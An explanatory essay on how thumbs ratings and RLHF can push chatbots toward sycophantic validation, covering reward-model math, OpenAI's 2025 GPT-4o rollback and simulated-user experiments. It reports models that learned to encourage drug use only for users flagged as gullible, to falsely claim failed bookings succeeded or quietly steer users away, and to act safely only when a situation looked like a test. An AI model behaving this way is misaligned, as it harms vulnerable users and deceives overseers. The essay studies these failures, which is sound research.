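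Because people were randomly assigned their replies, this is stronger evidence than the Claude ratings that the replies people approve of can differ from those that give good advice. But the study compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not test a reply that, like the clinician's, acknowledges the hurt and then questions the conclusion. One of their results is encouraging for that approach. Endorsing what people had done affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, while a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either.

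The study also wasn't designed to test distressed users. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues say they asked participants for relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Repairing a relationship isn't always the right outcome either, since a person who has just left a violent partner may need to hear that they were right to go.

People may not notice that a chatbot is flattering them. Stanford University's (2026) account of the research describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Participants in the experiments often called sycophantic models objective or fair, and raters who mistake agreement for impartial judgment have no reason to give it a lower score.

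### Why a high rating can mislead

Martin rates the reply within seconds, but it may take months for him to lose touch with his friends. By then he is unlikely to change his thumbs-up, so the training data would record his relief but not the lost friendships.

Most users never rate anything, which can further distort the ratings. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a reply and half of them are unhappy with it. If 4% of the happy users and 1% of the unhappy ones rate it, the company receives 20 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down. That is 80% approval, about the same as Claude's baseline, for a reply that half the users disliked. These response rates are invented, and Anthropic thinks that both very good and very bad conversations are overrepresented in its feedback. But if people who feel let down in a painful conversation tend to leave without rating the reply, it will look better than it was.

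A reply can also bring real relief without doing any lasting good. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Brief comfort may still be worth having, but a high rating is not evidence that the reply helped beyond that evening.

The rater's own state may be another source of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the paid workers who compare replies for reward models judge differently under strain, for instance after long exposure to disturbing material. They suggest that strained raters favour immediate, unconditional validation. If a fraction f of all judgments comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance that they choose the validating reply by δ, the overall chance of that choice goes from p₀ to

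p₀ + fδ.

With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a reply that raters would otherwise choose half the time wins 53% of comparisons. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't correct this, because averaging removes random errors but not errors in the same direction. Later stages of training could enlarge this small advantage.

This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no test on real raters. The pilot study it proposes would check only whether certain features of model-written text can be measured reliably. The hypothesis's most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires records that companies hold. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, which is related but different work. The hypothesis might apply more directly to users like Martin, who are upset when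 they rate a reply, but the paper does not study them.

### When people want comfort, and when they don't

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed discussions from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Praise at the start of every answer irritated many users. One user with anxiety complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything and supplied illness statistics on request, which worsened the anxiety. Thumbs-down ratings from users like these would push training away from validation. But people dealing with trauma, isolation or mental health problems often sought affirmation deliberately and valued it. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their sample doesn't measure how common either attitude is among users in general.

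Treating every wish for comfort or guidance as a mistake would be condescending. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, and they do not regard deference as harmful in itself. Patients, for example, often sensibly defer to doctors. Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering when it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values, and they see a greater risk of this without informed consent. They also say that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before protecting the user's independence.

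Martin might reasonably want an evening of sympathy without debate. His approval of the sentence about how much the silence hurts would then be a good guide for training, but his approval of the sentence about his friends would not, because he can want comfort without wanting to believe something false about them.

### The missing comparison

The conversations flagged in the Claude study only partly overlap with conversations with distressed users. If Claude scripts every message a cheerful person sends to a new date, the conversation could be flagged for action distortion. A conversation in which a suicidal person receives careful help would not be flagged. In the December sample, severe vulnerability was about four times as common as severe reality distortion. The two tend to occur together, but Sharma and colleagues report thumbs-up rates by type of disempowerment, not by the user's vulnerability.

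Their results therefore don't show that distressed users prefer harmful validation more than other people do. A correlation between distress and high ratings also wouldn't show that distress causes the high ratings, because people who already like agreement might both confide more in a chatbot and rate it more generously.

Anthropic could narrow this gap with data it already has, since the researchers also classified the rated conversations for vulnerability. It could compare how vulnerable users and others rated validating and non-validating replies on the same topic in the same month. To find out whether distress itself changes people's ratings, researchers would need repeated ratings from the same people, when they are upset and when they are not. To avoid exposing anyone to harmful advice, they could compare two safe replies, one purely sympathetic and one that adds a gentle question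 to the sympathy. They could ask for a second rating some weeks later, when people would know more about whether the reply had helped.

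## How training on ratings strengthens validation

If raters mildly prefer validating replies, the next model can develop a much stronger habit of validation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when a single round of training has this effect. The paper studies sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief, but its central result holds for any behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't, including the remark about Martin's friends.

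### One round of training

RLHF tries to raise the reward model's scores without moving the new model too far from the original, because a model that moves too far can end up producing strange replies that score well and help nobody. Formally, training maximises

average reward − (1/k) × distance from the original model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and k is the optimisation strength. With a small k, the distance term dominates and the model hardly changes. With a large k, the scores dominate. The exact solution to this problem is

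new probability of reply y = original probability of y × exp(k × r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reply's reward and Z is the average of exp(k × r) over the original model's replies, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, training adds no new replies. It makes the high-scoring replies that the model could already write more common, and the low-scoring ones rarer.

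Now give every reply a number v, which is 1 if the reply validates and 0 if it doesn't. The new model's rate of validation is the average of v × exp(k × r) over the original model's replies, divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate leaves

change in rate = Cov(v, exp(k × r)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So validation rises exactly when validating replies tend to have larger weights, exp(k × r), than the original model's other replies to the same message. This can happen even if raters don't like validation in general, as long as they prefer it to the model's other replies, which is more likely if those are cold or preachy.

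Suppose the original model endorses Martin's view of his friends in 20% of its replies, and these replies all score 0.5 higher than the rest. With k at 2, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, and the share of endorsing replies doubles to about 40%. The same gap and k have very different effects on models with other starting shares.

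| Validating replies before training | After training | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

For two kinds of reply, the covariance formula becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the original share of validating replies, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always answers the same way. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a model that is confident of its answer whatever the user believes would hardly change. A model can be that confident about the capital of France, but not about whether Martin's friends value him. Ratings may therefore move models more on personal questions than on the factual ones that most sycophancy tests use.

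The share in the first row of the table nearly tripled, which makes the result less reassuring than an increase of only 1.7 points may seem. If the behaviour in question is confirming delusions, the number of confirmed delusions has also nearly tripled.

The example also assumes that all replies of one kind score the same. In reality scores vary, and when k is large, the highest-scoring replies have most of the influence. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while nine in ten of the other replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3, perhaps because it acknowledges Martin's hurt and then asks about a friend. Endorsements still have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and with k at 0.5 their share rises from 20% to 23%. With k at 2, it falls to 4%, because the rare excellent reply outweighs everything else. The reverse can happen if a few validating replies score exceptionally well. Stronger training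 therefore doesn't always increase validation, and can reduce it if the model sometimes writes gentler replies that score very well.

### How biased choices become biased rewards

The reward gap in these examples has to come from somewhere, and in ordinary RLHF it comes from human choices. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and developers fit the reward model so that its scores predict which reply wins. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

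chance that reply A beats reply B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A wins a fraction w of the comparisons, the fitted gap between the two rewards is ln(w / (1 − w)). A gap of 0.5 corresponds to winning about 62% of the time, so if raters choose the endorsing reply that often, its share doubles from 20% to 40% when k is 2. In the earlier hypothetical, strained raters raised the endorsing reply's win rate to 53%, which gives a gap of only 0.12. That would raise its share from 20% to 24% when k is 2, and to 45% when k is 10.

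Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version. For every pair of one agreeing reply and one correcting reply, they convert w, the chance that raters prefer the agreeing reply, into ln(w / (1 − w)), then average the results. If human choices fit the formula, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when this average is positive. If the choices fit only roughly, agreement still scores higher if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

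Win rates can be a misleading guide to how training will affect validation. Suppose nine in ten validating replies are mildly popular and win 60% of their comparisons, while the remaining tenth endorse a dangerous plan and win only 1%. Validating replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than that of the other replies, because losing 99 times in 100 implies a very low score. Extremely weak training would therefore slightly reduce validation. Stronger training, with k at 2 and all the other replies scoring alike, would almost eliminate the dangerous endorsements but increase mild validation enough to raise the total share of validating replies from 20% to 34%. Training on ratings could thus remove the flagrant cases that a safety team looks for while making the ordinary ones more common.

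Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that share it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are more worrying than ratings from paid raters, because users who give a thumbs up or down are rating replies to their own messages.

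The covariance result applies to any reward, including one based on thumbs ratings. The results about comparisons don't apply directly, because thumbs ratings aren't comparisons. As a hypothetical example, if validating replies get 85% approval and others get 80%, and a developer uses the log-odds of approval, ln(w / (1 − w)), as the reward, the reward gap is about 0.35. With k at 2, that is enough to raise the share of validating replies from 20% to 33%.

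### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's previous one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each message, the researchers had a model write 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with existing public reward models trained on human comparisons.

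The reward models scored the correction higher on most messages, but on roughly 30% to 40% they scored the agreeing replies higher on average. That proportion was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next checked whether this tilt predicted the effect of optimisation. They applied best-of-N sampling, as in the Claude study, to replies from a separate model. Choosing from a larger group of replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user's mistake where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. An openly available model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

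These opposite movements could cancel out in an average over all messages. That might explain why, in the earlier result from Claude, the share of disempowering replies barely changed as the group grew. Sorting those prompts by which kind of reply the reward model scored higher would show whether this happened.

The researchers did not control for tone or length, a weakness that matters for emotional conversations. A model instructed to support the user probably also writes in a more encouraging tone, so some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for encouragement. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones with private data.

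### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop a round of training from increasing sycophancy. Whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from its reward:

λ = (1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

or nothing if this number is negative. In the example with Martin, m₁ is e times m₀ and k is 2, so the penalty is 0.5. It cancels the reward gap exactly, and endorsements stay at 20%. The researchers prove that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the original, this one is closest to what training would otherwise have produced. The developer therefore gives up as little as possible of what else the ratings teach. But the penalty only prevents an increase, and a model that was too agreeable before training will remain so.

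To penalise agreement with false beliefs, a developer needs to detect agreement and know which messages contain a false belief. Agreement is hard to detect when a reply implies it by omission, and training against an imperfect detector rewards whatever forms of agreement the detector misses. Knowing which beliefs are false is even harder in Martin's case, since he may be right about his friends. Penalising agreement with everything he said would also penalise the sentence about how much the silence must hurt. The penalty is more practical for plainly false claims, such as a user's belief that they live in a computer simulation and can prove it.

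Calculating a separate penalty for every message would also take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all messages with false beliefs, which keeps the average from rising but would overcorrect some conversations and undercorrect others. They did not train a model with either kind of penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward before picking the best reply.

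### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case in which ratings may have had such an effect on a deployed chatbot. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

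This could happen even if nobody altered the primary signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores validating replies 0.5 lower than others, while the thumbs signal scores them 1 point higher. With k at 2, training on the primary reward alone would cut the share of validating replies from 20% to 8%. If the developer instead gives each signal half the weight, validating replies score 0.25 higher than others, and their share rises from 20% to 29%.

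*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

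OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, also looked good, but none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. People who had talked to the model at length had doubts. OpenAI reported that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a stronger account, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result. Either way, the company knew of some unease and launched the update because users had liked it.

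The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also described more serious effects, saying the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

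The update may have pleased testers but angered users because the A/B tests measured approval in aggregate, and flattery that pleases someone in a single reply may grate after a week. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is consistent with this. In it, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Alternatively, the people who complained in public may have differed from the typical tester, in which case many users may have kept liking the update until OpenAI withdrew it.

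### How much the ratings were to blame

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its published explanation. It called its findings an early assessment, said that each of the changes "may have played a part", and described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. OpenAI has not described a test that would separate the causes, which would require training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models.

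OpenAI restored an update from late March, known inside the company as GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic. This makes a single cause less plausible, because the signal introduced in April can't explain sycophancy that was already there in March. Ratings might still have contributed to the earlier sycophancy, because OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs feedback as one of the ways it normally teaches its models to apply its principles.

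OpenAI also didn't trace the problem to distressed users. It referred to ratings from ChatGPT users in general, and never said that people in crisis rated validating replies more highly or supplied a large part of the data. The episode isn't evidence of a loop running over many rounds either, since at most, ratings of earlier models' replies helped shape one update, which the company withdrew within days. Still, the episode shows that a major developer used approval as a reward, that the resulting model became noticeably more validating, and that the A/B test results were then in that model's favour and didn't reveal the problem.

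### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It planned an optional early testing phase for users willing to give feedback, and said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily in how it collects and uses feedback.

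Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up given within seconds, but it doesn't rule out dependence. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot in place of friends may be satisfied with it for years.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful over time. OpenAI said it cared less about how long people spent in the product than about whether they did what they came to do. It still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI did not say in any of these statements that it had stopped using ratings as a reward. It may have reduced their weight, filtered them or used them only for some kinds of conversation, and each of these changes would affect validation differently.

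OpenAI has since explained in much more detail, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), how a different reward went wrong. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins very often, and the company traced this to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to favour replies that mentioned the creatures over replies to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

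During training, the habit spread to responses generated without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion as in responses generated with them. OpenAI also found many examples mentioning the creatures in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, and warned that reusing a model's own outputs as training data can strengthen a habit further. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

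OpenAI applied this reward only in one personality, but it also changed replies outside that personality. If a company rewarded validation only in emotional conversations, the model might similarly start validating users who had never asked for comfort. The comparison is limited because this reward was for a playful style and did not come from users' ratings, and a verbal tic is much simpler than a tendency to endorse false beliefs.

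### Demand for a validating model

Approval can also shape later models through business decisions, even when it isn't used as a training reward. The choice of HH was partly such a decision. Shipping the candidate that wins an A/B test resembles best-of-N sampling, except that it selects among whole models rather than individual responses.

OpenAI later faced more public pressure over GPT-4o. In August 2025, it replaced the model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October, the head of ChatGPT had declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer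 model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said these complaints had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). Some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. The newer models gained improvements to personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had also made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, which is easier to reverse than training.

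OpenAI's account establishes that demand influenced how warm later models were, but not that those models agreed more with false beliefs. In the earlier experiments on advice, endorsement rather than warmth swayed people's judgment, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that the two are hard to separate in training. Letting users choose a warmer tone at least avoids imposing it on everyone, though the people it affects most may be among those who choose it.

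Many of GPT-4o's supporters were dissatisfied with its replacements. Fortune (2026) reported complaints that GPT-5.2 didn't connect with users in the same way, partly because of safeguards that discouraged the kinds of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it," one user wrote of being told "I love you". 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account of the campaign to save the model, mentions autistic users who relied on it to sort out their feelings and express themselves. It also cites an analysis of nearly 1,500 posts, in which some people wanted to keep GPT-4o for work and others saw it as a unique companion.

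The number of such users is uncertain. OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times larger. A petition to release the model's weights objected that the 0.1% figure understated demand, since ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all.

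OpenAI went ahead with GPT-4o's retirement on 13 February 2026. Two weeks later, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. By 11 October, the main petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, while the one asking for its weights had only 472. Supporters were asking for less by then. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group had asked OpenAI to publish the weights or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. 凤凰网 reported that the company had not responded. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date that access ends.

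User demand made the model's successors warmer and delayed its retirement by about six months, but did not prevent it. OpenAI also faced opposing pressure from public ridicule, which had ended the April 2025 update within days, and from lawsuits. Families began suing the company that August, and in November seven more lawsuits accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight US states have since sued the company over risks to vulnerable users.

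One of these legal actions may reveal more about the role of ratings. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention. Those records might include comparisons of models trained with and without thumbs ratings, or the weight that ratings now carry in training.

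## How a model can learn to treat vulnerable users differently

Training on ratings can change a model's replies to different users in different ways. Suppose Martin approves of a reply that disparages his friends, while another lonely user gives the same reply a thumbs-down. A model would earn the best ratings by agreeing with Martin and being more careful with the other user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training can produce such a model. The users were simulated, but the experiment is the closest one to the feedback loop because the researchers repeatedly trained a model on ratings of its own latest conversations.

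### The training cycle

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been trained for safety. In each round, the model replied to a new set of messages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in the voices of various users. Another language model took the user's role and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the model on these two groups, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

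The model was trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it doesn't need comparisons between two replies to the same message. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on only the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable. Imitating highly rated conversations may therefore be enough to cause the problem.

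The simulated users came to the chatbot with four kinds of request.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Feels a strong urge to do something harmful | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
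| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking about it | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The therapy-like setting covered twelve problems, including gambling, drinking, violence and social isolation. Each conversation consisted of one message and one reply. Before the message, the model received notes like those a memory feature might store, covering the user's age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits.

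At first, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, and within a few rounds the model was giving it. In one example, a chef who had once overdosed on heroin wondered about taking some before a food critic's visit, and the model said a small hit was a great idea.

The ratings were designed to favour such replies, but the model might not have learned to write them. It behaved almost entirely safely in this setting at first, and training can't reinforce replies that a model never produces, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates with a small artificial model. Llama's replies evidently still varied enough after safety training for the ratings to have an effect, perhaps starting with replies that were only slightly too indulgent.

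### When one user in fifty rewards harm

Many people who confide a harmful urge would rather hear a difficult truth than get encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy-like setting into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who did not. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Both groups were struggling, so the model had to distinguish among distressed users.

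Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers illustrated this with a user called Mateo, who asked for help with his anger after shouting at his sous-chef and snapping at his wife. When the notes accompanying his message described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and suggested exploring its causes. When the same message came with notes describing him as gullible, the model blamed his "weak and incompetent" staff and family and said his wife should be more submissive.

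A short calculation shows why training favours this split. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by a and lowers anyone else's by c. If the notes and message imply a probability q that the user is gameable, encouragement raises the expected rating when

q × a > (1 − q) × c, or equivalently q > c / (a + c).

If a and c are equal, encouraging harm improves ratings only when q exceeds one half. A model that couldn't tell users apart would have a q of 2% for everyone, so it would get better ratings by never encouraging harm. If the model has notes that identify gameable users almost perfectly, q is close to 1 for them and close to 0 for everyone else. It then gets the best ratings by encouraging harm only with gameable users, however rare they are.

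Rare users can also make up a large share of the positive training examples. Only the top-rated 6.25% of conversations became positive examples. If that included every conversation with a gameable user, 2% of users would supply 32% of the positive examples.

An average over all users can hide the change or even make it look like an improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training a model encourages harmful urges in 5% of its replies to every user. After training, it does so in 80% of its replies to the gameable 2% of users and 1% of its replies to everyone else. The overall rate falls from 5% to about 2.6%, even though gameable users receive harmful encouragement sixteen times as often as before.

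Ratings from paid workers allow less of this targeting. Martin's message contains clues about how he will rate a reply, but usually none about the worker who will judge it. A model trained on workers' ratings could still learn to validate lonely people in general, if workers prefer such replies, but it couldn't single out those who reward agreement.

### How the model recognised these users

Notes that describe someone as gullible make it easy to tell gameable users from the rest, so the researchers tried other ways of distinguishing the two groups. Half of the users in these checks were gameable.

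When Williams and colleagues removed the notes but left fairly clear differences between the two groups' messages, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. When the differences were only subtle, it had trouble identifying a user's group from a single message but not after a second exchange. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so only users' later replies could reveal their group. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others.

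In another check, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and again the model learned faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful with them, which slows its discovery of harmful replies that earn high ratings. The colour result also means a model can treat vulnerable people worse without having a concept of vulnerability. Anything that predicts approval can be a cue, such as a dialect, the hour of the night or a recent bereavement.

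However, these checks don't show that a subtle cue would be enough if only 2% of users were gameable. Suppose a certain phrase appears in messages from 90% of gameable users and 5% of the others. If half of all users are gameable, about 95% of the people who use the phrase are gameable. If only 2% of all users are gameable, that share drops to 27%, and encouraging everyone who uses the phrase would lower the average rating when a and c are equal. The 2% result therefore depends on a strong cue, such as the explicit notes. In a real chatbot, long conversations and stored profiles might provide such a cue, but the experiment didn't test this.

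Models can also learn to respond differently to different inputs when no harmful advice is involved. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can teach a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies from its earlier training data. This helps when a geometry problem needs a different approach from an algebra problem. In the therapy-like setting, the model learned from ratings to make a similar choice based on who would approve.

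### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests or doubts an answer. The second measures whether the model's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when the user says they like it or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

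| Model | Sycophancy on quiz answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| After therapy-like training, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| After therapy-like training, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After therapy-like training with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When all users were gameable, two of the scores rose somewhat, but much less than one might expect for a model that recommends heroin. When only 2% were gameable, the model scored no worse than the original. None of the tests includes a user in trouble or notes about such a user, so they were unlikely to trigger the learned behaviour.

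Asking the model about its principles didn't reveal the problem either. A model trained with 10% gameable users answered that recommending substance use was never excusable, yet it urged a gameable user with a methamphetamine addiction to take the drug to get through his shifts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports a related problem in four other test environments. A model's ordinary performance score could hold steady or improve while the model used a hidden shortcut more often, such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test.

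Williams and colleagues also had this model write out its reasoning before each reply. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In the methamphetamine case, it also included the line "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back". A monitor that looked only for hostile intentions could miss such reasoning, even though this passage openly links validation to repeat visits. This is weak evidence of a plan to create dependence, because the researchers used a very insistent prompt to get detailed reasons, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

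### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding two public datasets of human judgments about safe and unsafe replies to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy-like setting. They improved the benchmark scores, as the last row of the table shows, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model had become safer. General safety examples probably include few users described in notes as gullible, and so do little to counter what the model learns about those users from the ratings.

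Next, they had GPT-4o-mini inspect the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a plain question about whether the reply was harmful
- the same question, with a written set of principles to apply
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the plain question again, but with vetoed replies used as examples of what to avoid

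Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best across the four settings. Using the harm score together with training against vetoed replies did not combine their benefits.

The filters had different weaknesses in different settings. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the GPT-4o-mini filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, and the remaining ones were much milder than the typical output of the model being trained. The model still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline examples, probably because the most indulgent replies that passed the filter still got the highest ratings. Training on those would make the model more indulgent in general, including in replies too extreme to pass the filter.

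In the booking conversations, the unfiltered model learned to pretend that failed bookings had succeeded. With a filter, the model instead learned to steer users away from booking. When one user wanted a film festival pass but worried about the subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking tool had failed. GPT-4o-mini, the filter, had access to the error, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still let many such replies through.

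Steering persisted because it avoided both the bad rating for admitting an error and the veto for an obvious lie. A filter on conversations with distressed users could have a similar effect. If it removed replies that called Martin's friends worthless, the ratings might instead favour replies that never suggest contacting them. Each such reply would look harmless, and reviewers would have to compare many conversations to see that the model had stopped encouraging lonely people to see anyone.

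### How much the experiment can show

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who take the risky action always have a good time. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge and did not try to estimate how often it does. They argue that the simulated users need not resemble most people, since a small minority who reward harmful replies could be enough for manipulation to emerge. This is a good answer to the objection that most users are sensible, but it assumes that such a minority exists and that the model can recognise it.

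The researchers ran no experiments with real users, because repeatedly deploying the models would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically difficult. They cite instead a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual questions and code. The researchers consider that study a conservative guide, since a model can learn more about a user than about a hired evaluator. Wen's study makes it more credible that ratings can reward deception, but it did not involve distressed people or test whether models single out some of them.

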